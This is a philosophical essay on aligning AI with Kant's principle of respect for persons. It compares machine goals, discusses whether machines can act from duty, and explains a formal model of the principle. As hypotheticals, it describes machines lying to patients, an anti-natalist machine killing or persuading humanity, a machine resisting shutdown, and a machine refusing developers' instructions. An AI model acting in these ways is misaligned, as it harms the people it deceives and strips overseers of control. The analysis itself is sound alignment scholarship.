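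The patient's behaviour suggests she would rather not have the treatment. But Russell, following economists, understands preferences as rankings of whole future lives, and she presumably ranks the life in which she recovers above the one in which she doesn't. Her refusal then looks like a mistake. Wright sees some danger that the machine will decide she "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the usual proposal for cases involving several people is to satisfy their preferences in aggregate, so her family's wish to see her treated would count too.

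Suppose a treatment would add ten years to a patient's life. Honest encouragement persuades six patients in ten to accept it, and a lie about the pain persuades nine. Lying therefore gains an average of nine years per patient and honesty gains six, so a machine that maximises welfare will lie unless it expects the deception to do more harm than the loss of three years.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) proposes a related motive, kindness, which it defines as an intrinsic motivation to maximise another individual's reward. In the paper's formula, the machine maximises the reward it expects that individual to receive at the next step. It relies on estimates because it cannot observe what the individual finds rewarding. Taken literally, the formula might lead the machine to help the patient avoid the hospital, because she would feel relief at once but recover much later.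 If the machine also counted later rewards, it would have the same reason to lie as the welfare machine.

Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* suggests giving a machine the final goal of loving everyone equally. The aim is to avoid what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves a goal as worded but defeats its purpose, for example by making people happy with electrodes in their brains. People asked by psychologists what love involves consistently mention trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. They also find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but doesn't care about that person's well-being for its own sake.

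A loving machine would care whether the patient recovered, but it might not accept her refusal. Prinzing says that a man who loves Bea may decline to give her the house she wants if he thinks it would be bad for her, and loving parents make their children take medicine. Prinzing expects a loving machine to be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of the good, because autonomy is an important part of well-being. But the other parts of the patient's well-being can outweigh her autonomy.

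Prinzing also holds that love sets limits on what we may do. A man who killed someone to save five others with the victim's organs could not plausibly claim that he loved his victim. But a husband who told his frightened wife that an operation wouldn't hurt could still plausibly say he loved her. Prinzing quotes the philosopher David Velleman, who regards respect and love as the "required minimum and optional maximum responses to one and the same value". On that view, the husband may have loved his wife and still have failed to give her the respect he owed her.

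**Doing whatever is right.** Bostrom has considered programming a machine to discover moral facts and act on them. Wright and Sparks (2023) make a similar proposal in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They want machines to reason about which ends are good, because they think a machine that efficiently satisfied pointless wishes would not be truly intelligent.

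If such a machine succeeded, it would treat the patient rightly by definition, and it could correct mistakes in any principle we gave it, such as Kant's view of animals. But nobody can predict what it would conclude. Prinzing notes that it would first have to work out what moral facts are, and probably learn about them from humans, who disagree about morality at every level. Under one version of the instruction, the machine must shut down if it finds that there are no moral facts.

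A machine that values humanity treats the decision as the patient's to make. It accepts her refusal and offers to help with her fear, perhaps by explaining what pain relief is available or by putting her in touch with somebody who has had the treatment. It doesn't tell her the treatment is painless.

| Final goal | Response to her refusal | If only a lie would persuade her |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Drops the matter | Lies if the person in charge tells it to |
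| Satisfying preferences | Depends on which preferences it goes by | Lies unless she minds deception more than she wants to recover |
| Maximising welfare | Keeps trying | Lies if the expected benefit exceeds the harm |
| Love of humanity | Encourages her | Probably tells the truth, though a lie might seem loving |
| Doing whatever is right | Whatever it concludes | Whatever it concludes |
| Valuing humanity | Accepts it and offers help | Tells the truth |

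The comparison is a little unfair, because a competent adult's decision about her own body is the kind of case that suits Kantians best. A fire in a barn full of horses would suit the welfare machine better.

### People as choosers

Wright first disagrees with Russell about how a machine, before it acts, should interpret what people do. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, separate working out someone's objectives from helping with them. They argue that the economic model handles the first task badly because it leaves out weakness of will, in which people know what they ought to do but fail to do it. Wright thinks the patient's problem is weakness of will, and that she is giving in to her fear rather than lacking information.

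Sparks and Wright give the example of Sherlock, an addict who has decided to stop taking a drug and keeps taking it. A machine that satisfies preferences has to determine whether he truly prefers to take the drug or to quit. Sparks and Wright argue that it doesn't help to add a second-order preference, that he wants the drug but wants not to want it. On the economic model his only fault is inconsistency, which the machine could remove equally well by helping him quit or by helping him feel comfortable about taking the drug. The machine needs a reason to side with his judgement, and his preferences alone don't provide one.

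In *Humanity Compatible AI*, Wright proposes that machines should instead interpret what people do as efforts to act autonomously. Wright uses "autonomy" to mean Kant's idea of free choice, including the ability to act for moral reasons. To apply this to the patient, a machine would have to distinguish at least three facts: she has adopted her own happiness as an end, she believes that this end requires the treatment, and she has decided not to have it. A single ranking of future lives does not distinguish them. Wright's machine would use her end and her belief to work out what help to offer, but her decision would determine what it may do to her.

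The preference machine might also sit by her bed and try to calm her. Wright says that it would do so to get her to take the treatment without protest, and would value her choice only because it led to her recovery. That would be using her power of choice merely as a means. The two machines might say the same things to her and differ only if calming her failed.

A patient may refuse treatment out of fear even though her own reason recommends it. In discussing paternalism, Sparks and Wright consider one argument for respecting that choice, which is that only a person's actual consent, not the consent they would have given if they had been more rational, can justify interfering with their freedom. On this view, even a weak-willed choice counts if it is voluntary. The case would be different if the patient were too terrified to choose at all, and a machine could find it hard to tell such panic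 from ordinary weakness.

### A reply from the preference side

A defender of Russell can say that people have preferences about how decisions are made as well as about results. Most adults want to make their own medical decisions, and a machine that had learned this would rank a future in which it tricked the patient well below one in which she chose for herself. Russell himself says that a properly designed machine would not intervene so much that people lost their autonomy, and might refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents eventually do. Since the machine would never be certain what people wanted, it would also have a reason to ask before acting.

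The preference approach also has a practical advantage, because researchers already have formal tools for inferring preferences from choices. Sparks and Wright concede that nobody has developed comparable tools for the richer, Aristotelian model of agency they discuss, and Wright's Kantian model would presumably need new ones too.

Wright anticipates part of this reply. Wright says that if the patient had strong preferences against manipulation, the machine would "at best treat me like a child who refuses to take her medicine". That may be so, but a defender of Russell could answer that the machine's attitude hardly matters if it behaves the same way as a machine that respects her.

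I would expect their conduct to differ in at least two situations.

The first arises as the machine learns more about her. It asks questions because it is uncertain about what she wants, so it has less reason to ask once it is confident. The second arises when the patient doesn't much mind being managed. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little all their lives may come to want little. A woman whose relatives have always decided things for her may barely object to deception. The preference machine would then have less reason to be honest with her than with a prouder patient, whereas a machine that valued humanity would owe both women the truth.

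Russell's defender could add a rule against manipulating people, whatever their preferences. This would solve the problem, but people's preferences would no longer explain why the rule holds. Tasioulas (2022) complains more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that an optimising mindset common among computer scientists and economists has given preference-based utilitarianism considerable influence in AI ethics, despite serious objections to it.

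### Whether Kantian machines would care how people fare

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers what would happen if AI systems adopted one of the moral theories humans have devised. A powerful utilitarian machine might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that could enjoy more pleasure. Kantian machines would have to avoid lying to humans or killing them, but "would not necessarily care for our wellbeing or flourishing". Hendrycks thinks Kantianism imposes few restrictions, so humans might still live poorly in a world increasingly designed by and for AIs.

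This description leaves out the duty to help people, which is also part of the humanity formula according to *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023). Machines that took over all paid work and then let people go hungry would violate the principle even if they never lied.

Hendrycks is still partly right, because the duty is wide and does not specify how much help anyone is owed. Suppose there were a thousand artificial persons for every human, each with its own projects. They could help one another most of the time, give humans enough to live on, and use most of the world's land and energy for purposes that meant nothing to us. It is not obvious that any of them would have failed in its duty. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a stronger concern for human flourishing, perhaps something like Prinzing's love, or avoid building machines with their own projects.

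Hendrycks also argues that competition favours agents with weak constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes earn more for its owner. A machine that valued humanity would be at the same disadvantage whenever a lie was profitable. This suggests that companies left to compete freely may not build machines that value humanity, but it doesn't count against using that value as a standard.

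### Whether such a machine would be safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine can be moral or safe without being both. A system is morally aligned, roughly, if rules that can reasonably be called moral largely guide what it does. It is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. An abusive chatbot that could talk only to a few thick-skinned researchers would be safe but not moral, while a machine that followed a plausible moral theory might cause a catastrophe. When morality and safety conflict, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because human extinction is irreversible and partly because we can't be sure that we have given a machine the right morality.

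The main argument starts from the view, common among deontologists, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. If harming is permissible only when it brings far greater benefits, and the pleasures of an ordinary life do not far exceed its pains, then having children is wrong, a conclusion called anti-natalism.

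A powerful machine that accepted it might expect people to use the machine, or its copies, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for instance by helping to colonise the galaxy. If it wanted to minimise the wrongs it would commit later, killing or disabling about 10 billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ would be an easy choice. If it refused to commit any wrong in doing so, it might persuade humanity to stop having children instead. It would need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else.

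D'Alessandro applies this reasoning to moderate and contractualist forms of deontology but does not examine the humanity formula. Kant's own view is strict, while many contemporary deontologists avoid exceptionless rules, so we have to ask which parts of the argument apply to the humanity formula.

The first part does not carry over directly, because the humanity formula concerns how agents treat persons, not how harms weigh against benefits, and a child who has not been conceived has no humanity to disregard. But D'Alessandro notes that one philosopher has found considerable support for anti-natalism in Kant, and a machine that relied on consent might reach the same conclusion, since no child can agree to being born. It is therefore safer to assume that a Kantian machine could become an anti-natalist and ask what it would do next.

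A machine that follows Kant's principle should not kill anyone, since it doesn't add up violations and try to minimise them. But a ban on using people merely as means does not clearly cover a machine that kills people to stop them having children, because it would be removing them as obstacles, not using them for anything. The other half of Kant's formula does cover this case, because it makes humanity an end never to be acted against. Developers could easily miss this gap and encode only the famous ban, leaving out the part that most clearly forbids extermination.

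Exceptions create another danger. In an early article Korsgaard suggested that Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil, similar to the laws of war. These would allow us to lie to a would-be murderer, for example, when behaving well "would make you a tool of evil". D'Alessandro points out that an anti-natalist machine might see itself in this position, and think it was acting in self-defence if it disabled the people who wanted to use it. Korsgaard may well be right about the murderer, but I think a developer would be wise to leave the exception out.

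Persuasion is harder to deal with. The humanity formula forbids deceit and coercion but permits honest argument. D'Alessandro observes that a superhumanly persuasive machine might not need to deceive anybody, and that it is unclear how much pressure counts as manipulation. Respecting people as choosers presumably requires more than telling them the truth. A machine with that respect would present the case for having children as well as the case against, and would not recruit leaders to coerce the rest of us. But a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous even if it tried not to manipulate people.

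*Absolutist AI* (2023) is more favorable to strict rules. It argues that there are substantial safety reasons to program absolute constraints into advanced systems, because a system with them would refuse to use some means even if its goals turned out to be wrong. Respect for humanity could supply such constraints.

D'Alessandro objects that absolute prohibitions handle risk badly. Nearly everything a machine does, including sending an ambulance across town, has some chance of killing somebody, so a ban on any risk would prevent it from acting. Developers could permit risks below a certain level, but any level would be arbitrary. They would also have to specify how the machine should choose between two forbidden acts, since a machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should cause the thousand deaths.

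Kantians who are reluctant to count lives face a similar difficulty. If a machine had to choose between losing half the population and losing all of it, a lottery weighted by numbers would still leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. Valuing humanity does not by itself determine how a machine should handle such cases, so developers would need separate rules for risk and for the number of lives at stake.

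### By what right developers choose

Even people who agree that a machine should be moral may object to giving it Kant's morality. Gabriel argues that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, and that no one could persuade them all to accept a single theory, even if it were true. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to a form of domination. Gabriel therefore sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles rather than finding the true ones.

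One of Gabriel's suggestions is to rely on human rights, which people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have supported for different reasons. Protection from violence has wide support but gives a machine little guidance about what to aim for. People agree less about rights to goods such as health care and education, which would give more guidance.

Kantians can reply that Gabriel's approach already assumes part of what they believe. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and objects to some people imposing their values on others. Someone who saw nothing wrong with using people as tools would have no reason to worry about this. The reply is good, but it supports only a small part of Kant's ethics and doesn't justify building in his views on suicide or animals.

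John Rawls shows how a developer might separate Kant's principle from Kant's theory of reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace Rawls's conception of the person most directly to Kant, but note that Rawls says as little as possible about what persons are made of or what agency ultimately is. A machine could likewise follow the rule that it must not deceive, coerce or exploit people who can choose their own ends, without relying on Kant's theory. A Catholic and an atheist could both accept this rule, each for their own reasons.

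The rule would still not be neutral. In some families, relatives expect to make medical decisions together and to keep a frightening diagnosis from the patient. A machine that refused to lie to the patient would be siding against those relatives. It could reduce the conflict by asking the patient beforehand how much she wanted to know and who should decide, since a patient who freely leaves a decision to her daughter has still made a choice.

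Agreement cannot be the final standard either. Sparks and Wright remark that slavery would be wrong even if everyone in the world, including the slaves, thought it permissible. Gabriel also accepts that machines may need limits that hold even where oppressive practices have wide local support. A reasonable approach would be to apply the same prohibitions everywhere and let communities decide how much help machines should give.

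### What the standard captures and what it misses

Valuing humanity is a good test of whether a machine cares about people for their own sake, whether it also cares about people who are of no use to it, and whether that concern limits what it will do for their own good. It is less useful for judging how strong the concern must be. D'Alessandro would not call a system aligned if it gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8. A machine could sincerely value the frightened patient and still deceive her to free a hospital bed if it valued the bed more.

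The standard also gives little guidance on how to treat beings that cannot choose their own ends. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in holding that we owe animals compassion but not justification, and a machine could respect every person it met without being motivated to avoid harming a horse. Developers who want a machine to treat animals well will need another basis for that part of its motive.

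Finally, the standard does not make a machine willing to be corrected. Russell's machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know something about their preferences that it doesn't. A machine that was sure of its duty to the patient might resist being switched off while she still needed its help. It could do this without deceiving anyone, by refusing and explaining why. Developers would therefore have to give it another reason to accept shutdown, and make sure that its concern for her did not override that reason.

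## Whether a machine can act out of respect or only conform to it

A machine could treat the frightened patient as it should and still have no regard for her. Kant illustrated this with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than an adult. *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* gives the passage in plain English. The customers get honest service, but the shopkeeper might set fair prices only to avoid losing trade, so we can't infer from his prices that he acts on principle.

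Such a shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains the distinction in Kant's terms, legality and morality. An act has legality if it matches what duty requires, whatever the motive, and morality only if duty is also the motive.

Kant thought the right motive gives an act its moral worth and also makes good conduct more reliable. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, which Lumen Learning reproduces, he warns that without this motive, conformity to the moral law is "only very contingent and uncertain". The prudent shopkeeper, like the borrowing agent whose firm was closing down, loses his reason to be honest when he retires. Developers need a machine to keep behaving well when circumstances change, even if its acts have no moral worth.

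Helping people out of kindness does not meet Kant's standard either. Kant describes a man who helps people because he enjoys it. The man deserves praise, but his kindness depends on his mood. If grief deadened his sympathy, he would need a sense of duty to go on helping.

### Respect and the holy will

For Kant, the motive is respect, which he describes as "the consciousness of the subjection of my will to a law". Respect is a feeling, but unlike affection or fear, it does not depend on what the agent hopes to gain or avoid. A shopkeeper who acts from respect need not be fond of the child, because seeing that he must not cheat her is enough to move him. Kant also held that respect for a person is ultimately respect for the moral law that the person exemplifies, so he saw no conflict between the two.

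People experience the moral law as a command because they often want to do something else. Kant contrasted them with a "holy will", such as God's, which always wants what is right. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) quotes his remark that for such a will "the ought is out of place". A holy will is perfectly good, but it never acts from duty, because it already wants to do what a command would require, such as being honest.

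Manna and Nath report the philosopher Thomas Powers's suggestion that a machine would not suffer from weakness of will, because its output would follow automatically once it had worked out what it ought to do. A machine might therefore seem to resemble a holy will. But in an essay in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker 2022), Benossi and Bernecker point out that machines can have conflicts of their own. A self-driving car may have one rule about protecting human life and another about keeping its passengers comfortable. If these rules can conflict, the car is more like a human being than like God, and something has to give the first rule priority, as respect does in people.

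### Freedom

In another of the essays, Schönecker outlines a simple Kantian argument that machines cannot have this motive. Acting from duty requires the freedom to determine oneself independently of natural causes. The laws of physics determine what a computer does, so it isn't free. Adding randomness would not make it free, because a free will follows its own law rather than acting by chance. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant dismissed weaker kinds of freedom as no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

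Human brains obey the laws of physics, just as machines do. Kant accepted that every human action has natural causes as an event in the world, but thought that the same action could still be free when considered apart from how it appears to us. Nobody can observe this freedom, and according to Benossi and Bernecker, Kant held that we learn of it only through our awareness of the moral law. In his example, a ruler threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone innocent. The man may doubt that he would be brave enough to refuse, but he knows that he ought to, and therefore that he could.

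If we learn of our freedom this way, inspecting a computer's circuits can't disprove its freedom any more than inspecting neurons can disprove ours. The argument leaves us without evidence that a machine is free, but it doesn't rule out that one could be.

Many philosophers, unlike Kant, think people can be free even if natural causes determine everything they do. They care more about whether an agent responds to reasons, and they disagree about machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one group who think a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent, and another who object that current systems merely act in accordance with reasons, not for them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Semler, who argues that AI systems may understand moral concepts and respond to moral reasons.

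### Feeling

Schönecker puts more weight on a second argument. On his reading of Kant, people know through reason what the moral law requires, but they learn only through the feeling of respect that it binds them. A computer without feelings might correctly calculate that a false promise breaks the moral law, but it would not grasp that it must not make one.

Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson to argue that computers have no feelings. Mary knows every physical fact about colour, but she has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so the physical facts had left something out. We can know everything about what a computer consists of and how it works, he argues, and these facts leave out no experience, because there is nothing it is like to be one.

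Mary's case does not support that last claim. She could also have known every physical fact about a human brain without learning what its owner felt. If physical facts don't reveal experience in a brain, their failure to reveal it in a computer doesn't show that the computer has none. Schönecker concedes that if minds developed out of matter, one might develop out of a computer. He considers this very unlikely because a computer is so primitive compared with even a single living cell, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. Hanna, in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, rules it out altogether because he holds that only living animals can be conscious or have free will.

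Language models can now explain why the lender deserves the truth, which makes the comparison with a sewing machine look weaker. But they learned to give such explanations from the writing of people who have feelings, so the explanations are poor evidence that the models have feelings too.

The holy will is also a problem for Schönecker, because it wills what is right without needing moral feelings, and he admits that it is not easy to say how. He distinguishes it from a computer by arguing that a computer has no will at all, because a will is directed at something and a computer's states are not. This shifts the argument away from feeling. He can still say that finite agents need respect to recognise the law as binding and to give it force against their other aims. A machine could presumably give the law that force through some unfelt mechanism. Whether it could recognise the law as binding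 depends on what recognition involves. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention Simonelli's account, on which a system can understand concepts without being able to feel.

### Goals that somebody else installed

Manna and Nath object that programmers choose a machine's rules to please its users, so the machine's will is what Kant called heteronomous, meaning its law comes from outside it. They add that because a program follows if-then rules to achieve goals, programming the categorical imperative (Kant's name for the moral law as a command) would turn it into a hypothetical imperative, which applies only to those who want a certain result.

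A rule is hypothetical in Kant's sense if it applies only because of something the agent wants, so a rule containing the word "if" can still be categorical. "If you make a promise, keep it" applies whatever the agent wants, while "If you want repeat customers, keep your promises" is hypothetical. A program could contain either kind of rule. The machine also need not follow a rule for the reason the programmer installed it. A father might teach his daughter to be honest because he thinks honest people do well in business, and she might grow up to be honest even when it loses her business.

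More generally, no child chooses its first principles, and Kant wrote that virtue "can and must be taught". If principles that came from someone else could never support acting from duty, nobody could act from duty.

Benossi and Bernecker offer a better version of the objection. Following Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, they say that people are autonomous because they make the moral law binding on themselves, not because they invented it. They think robots cannot do this, but say little about why. They also argue that any behaviour resembling desire in a robot would result from our programming, whereas nobody forces impulses into an animal. But sheepdogs have an urge to herd because shepherds bred it into them, and the urge is still their own.

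Parents give reasons to a child who can argue back and whose wants they did not design, whereas developers adjust the numbers inside a model directly and can start again if they dislike the result. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that other people can force me to act but can never force me to have an end, because only I can make something my end. Developers who train a machine to care about persons might seem to be attempting what he thought impossible. They could reply that they are forming an agent rather than coercing an existing one, much as early upbringing forms a child.

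The greatest difference may come later, when a daughter can examine what her parents taught her, reject some of it, and judge them by the rest, perhaps by telling her father that he cheats his tenants. A machine that had made regard for persons its own in this way would sometimes refuse its developers' instructions because of it. If it stopped caring about the lender as soon as its developers told it to, it would only have been obeying them. Developers who want the machine to hold the value as its own must therefore accept some loss of control.

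### Tonkens's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that building a Kantian moral agent would itself violate Kant's ethics. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White presents the argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make the machine free and rational, they have only built a tool that needs human direction. If they succeed, they have created a free and rational being in order to use it, and so have treated it merely as a means, which the machine's own principle forbids. Tonkens also noted that a free agent can do wrong, whereas machine ethicists want a robot that never does, and that such an agent would be entitled to rights they probably don't want to grant. Epoché Magazine (2024) published a similar argument against creating artificial persons only to serve human purposes.

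Kant's principle allows us to use others as a means if we also treat them as ends. A couple who have a child partly because they want someone to take over the farm don't wrong the child, but they would if they refused to let the child do anything else. Likewise, engineers would not be using a machine merely as a means if they left it free to decline work and took its own ends seriously, though few companies would pay to build one on those terms.

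White compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children and for what those children do. White also argues that Kant's principle requires us to build fully autonomous machines. This is hard to accept, since Dean's point that nobody has a duty to create more rational beings applies to engineers too, and we cannot wrong a machine by never building it.

Benossi and Bernecker prefer not to create robots that are moral agents. They argue that we may keep robots from becoming such agents because we can will a world in which everyone does so, but that we may not do the same to children, who already have the potential for practical reason. They add that we could not permissibly make a robot with moral standing sacrifice itself to save human lives, or exploit it for dull and dangerous work.

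Tonkens's worry about reliability is weaker, because Kant did not define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law. A holy will cannot do wrong, and Kant did not think this made it less free. So never doing wrong would not by itself make a machine unfree.

The objection that building the machine uses it merely as a means assumes that a machine with a Kantian motive would be a person. But a system might have a standing concern for people without being free or having a life of its own, in which case building it would wrong nobody.

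### Whether conformity is enough

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that machines lack freedom and autonomy and cannot act from duty, but denies that alignment requires these capacities. A child can do the right thing by copying honest adults before understanding why it is right. If banking software overpays a customer, or a sniffer dog misses a packet of drugs, something has gone wrong, but we don't blame the software or the dog. A machine can therefore be "morally constrained" without being morally accountable.

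Her position is more modest than the claim that a machine programmed with the categorical imperative could become a Kantian moral agent, which Chakraborty and Bhuyan examine in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* (2023). *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) supports her distinction, holding that we can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards but that responsibility for them stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the model.

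Sanwoolu applies the universal law formula rather than the humanity formula, partly because she thinks the humanity formula imposes requirements about rationality and the will that machines cannot meet. Avoiding it for this reason seems unnecessary, since a program can check whether the lender knows what he is agreeing to without having a will of its own. The universal law formula also raises the same difficulty, because it is about what an agent can will.

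Her comparison with children also shows a weakness in her view. University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* reports her point that children imitate what they see people do. Parents welcome this because they expect understanding to follow. A boy who has watched his mother return extra change may do the same in a shop, but if he has only learned to copy her, he may not know what to do when a website undercharges him.

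Developers can likewise train a machine on only a limited number of situations, and its behaviour in others depends on what it learned from those. A machine that had learned to tell the truth only when someone might check could behave perfectly throughout its training. Conformity in every situation would be enough for safety, but developers can't guarantee it. So even engineers who don't care about moral worth have reason to care what produces a machine's good behaviour.

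### A substitute for respect

Developers could instead aim for something that functions as respect does, without claiming that the machine feels respect. Like the first borrowing agent, the machine would need to care about persons for their own sake, whether or not it was being watched and whatever it could gain by betraying them. It would also have to act because of that concern.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses a weaker standard, defining a model's "moral motivation" as consistency between its stated moral principles and its outputs, including under stress. A hypocrite would fail this test, but a shopkeeper who announces fair prices and sticks to them to keep his customers could pass. So could a swindler who openly says that gullible people deserve to lose their money.

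Concern for the person must also explain the behaviour, because a machine can treat people fairly without it. A vending machine charges a child the same price as an adult, even when nobody is watching and however much its owner might gain by overcharging, but it has no concern for the child. Developers can test whether concern explains a program's behaviour by varying what is at stake for the person. Suppose a misprinted list gives ten times the usual price for a child's medicine. A program that simply follows the list charges that amount, while one that is concerned about customers queries it. If the "customer" is really an account the shop uses to test its till, overcharging it harms nobody, so the second program has no reason to object. Only experiments can show whether any existing model would behave like the second program.

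In most dealings, the lender would be as safe with a machine that met these conditions as with a person of principle. But the machine might feel nothing when it considered cheating him, and might never have made the principle binding on itself. Kant would probably have compared it to the man who enjoys helping. Fine-tuning could weaken the machine's concern for people, just as grief could deaden that man's sympathy, but the man could still help because he thought he ought to. Developers could try to give a machine a similar safeguard by training it to follow the principle as well as to care about people, though further training might remove both.

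The lender would also notice a difference between a friend and the machine if either lied to him. A friend who apologises accepts the blame. An apology from the machine might reliably indicate that it would not deceive him again, but he would still have to hold its makers responsible for the lie.

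## Writing the principle as a program

Developers could instead write Kant's principle into a machine's code as an explicit rule. They would know exactly which rule the machine was following, and further training could not weaken it, since training changes a model's weights and not the program around them. But a computer cannot apply the words "person", "means" and "end" until somebody replaces them with conditions it can check.

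*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, by Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, gives such conditions in nine definitions. They want to contribute to machine ethics and do not claim to have found the correct interpretation of Kant. Their central idea is that anyone an action uses as a means must also benefit from its goal.

### A model of means and ends

In one of the paper's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Alice's own happiness is not among his goals. The program needs eight pieces of information about this situation, which together make up a model, M = (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W).

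| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actions open to the agent | GiveFlowers |
| B | Background conditions outside the agent's control | None |
| C | Possible consequences | AliceHappy, CeliaHappy |
| F | Equations that fix whether each consequence happens | AliceHappy := GiveFlowers; CeliaHappy := AliceHappy |
| G | The goals of each action | For GiveFlowers: CeliaHappy |
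| P | The persons who count morally, including the agent | Bob, Alice, Celia |
| K | Which actions and consequences affect which persons, for good (+) or ill (−) | (AliceHappy, Alice, +); (CeliaHappy, Celia, +) |
| W | The situations to judge, each with its background conditions and exactly one action | Bob gives the flowers |

Everything in A, B and C is either true or false. The sign ":=" means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The equations must not be circular, so the program can always calculate the consequences from the action and the background.

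The program also has to determine what causes what. It counts y as a cause of z, written y ⇝ z, if both are true and z would have been false if y had been false. To test this, it sets y to false and recalculates everything that depends on y.

Let a be the action under judgement, g any of its goals, and p any person in P. The main definitions are then:

- End(p) is true if at least one g is good for p and no g is bad for p.
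- Means₁(p) is true if there is some v, either a itself or a consequence, such that a ⇝ v, v affects p, and v ⇝ g for at least one g.
- Means₂(p) is true if there is some v such that a ⇝ v and v affects p, whether or not v contributes to a goal.
- The action a is permissible if End(p) is true for every p for whom Means(p) is true.

Means₁ and Means₂ are two readings of "treated as a means", and the modeller chooses between them. Lindner and Bentzen think Means₁ is closer to what people ordinarily have in mind. With that reading, the program judges Bob's flowers as follows:

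1. GiveFlowers is true, so the equations make AliceHappy true, and that makes CeliaHappy true.
2. Without the flowers Alice would not be happy, so GiveFlowers ⇝ AliceHappy. K records that AliceHappy affects Alice.
3. If the program forces AliceHappy to be false, CeliaHappy becomes false too, so AliceHappy ⇝ CeliaHappy. Since CeliaHappy is Bob's goal, Means₁(Alice) is true.
4. Bob's only goal is CeliaHappy, and K records no effect of this on Alice, so End(Alice) is false.
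5. Alice is a means but not an end, so the action is impermissible.

Celia passes the check because Bob's goal is good for her, and K records no effect on Bob. If we add AliceHappy to Bob's goals and change nothing else, End(Alice) becomes true and the program permits the flowers. A Python library called HERA carries out these checks. It reads a description like the one in the table and returns True or False.

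### Where the verdicts go wrong

Most people would see nothing wrong with Bob's flowers, which please everybody they affect. Lindner and Bentzen accept the verdict and treat it as a distinctive feature of Kant's principle. They also accept that a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings as one of their goals, and that someone who fights off a would-be murderer must aim, among other things, to keep the attacker out of jail.

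By this standard, a customer who buys a kettle wrongs the shop assistant unless the customer is also trying to provide the assistant with a wage. Kant's word "merely" was meant to allow such ordinary purchases, but in this model an action treats someone as an end only if it has a goal that is good for them.

The model forbids the false promise. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money, and K records this goal as bad for her, so she is a means and not an end. But the model doesn't represent deception or consent. If Alice knows that Bob can't repay her and decides to give him the money, the program still forbids him to accept the gift if the modeller counts being 100 dollars poorer as bad for her.

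The program is also too lenient because it has no term for consent. Lindner and Bentzen show that it allows Bob to amputate his own leg in order to survive, because the amputation is bad for him but his goal is good for him. The case of the machine that lies to a frightened patient about the pain so that she will accept treatment and recover has the same structure. The lie is bad for her but the goal, her recovery, is good for her, so the program permits the lie. This is a serious failure, since ruling out well-meant deception was one of the main reasons for choosing Kant's principle.

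Other verdicts depend on how the modeller writes an equation. In another of the examples, Alice is drowning after an accident and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is Drown := Accident and not Rescue. Forcing Refrain to be false leaves this equation unchanged, so Bob's refraining does not cause the drowning, and both readings permit refraining. The modeller could instead have written Drown := Accident and Refrain. Bob always does exactly one of the two things, so both equations give the same result in every situation the model allows. With the second equation, however, refraining causes the drowning, and the program forbids it under Means₂. Philosophers have long argued about whether letting someone die is a way of doing something to them, but here the answer depends on which variable the modeller used.

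Lindner and Bentzen point out that the simple definition of cause also creates a loophole when a second cause would have been enough. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the shot does not count as a cause of his death, because he would have died anyway. If K records only the death as bad for him, the program finds no effect on him and permits the shooting. A more elaborate definition of causation could close this loophole.

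Choosing between the readings is also a moral decision. In the standard trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a tram from five people to one. Means₁ permits this because the five would be just as safe if the one person survived. Means₂ forbids it because pulling the lever causes the death of someone who gains nothing from the goal.

### Counting the people helped

Both readings let Bob ignore Alice while she drowns, so Lindner and Bentzen add a rule for Kant's wide duties, which they call the meritorious principle. Among the permissible actions, the agent must choose one whose goals are good for the largest number of persons. Bob must rescue Alice because rescuing her is good for one person and refraining is good for nobody. The rule would also require sending a lifeboat to five stranded people instead of one.

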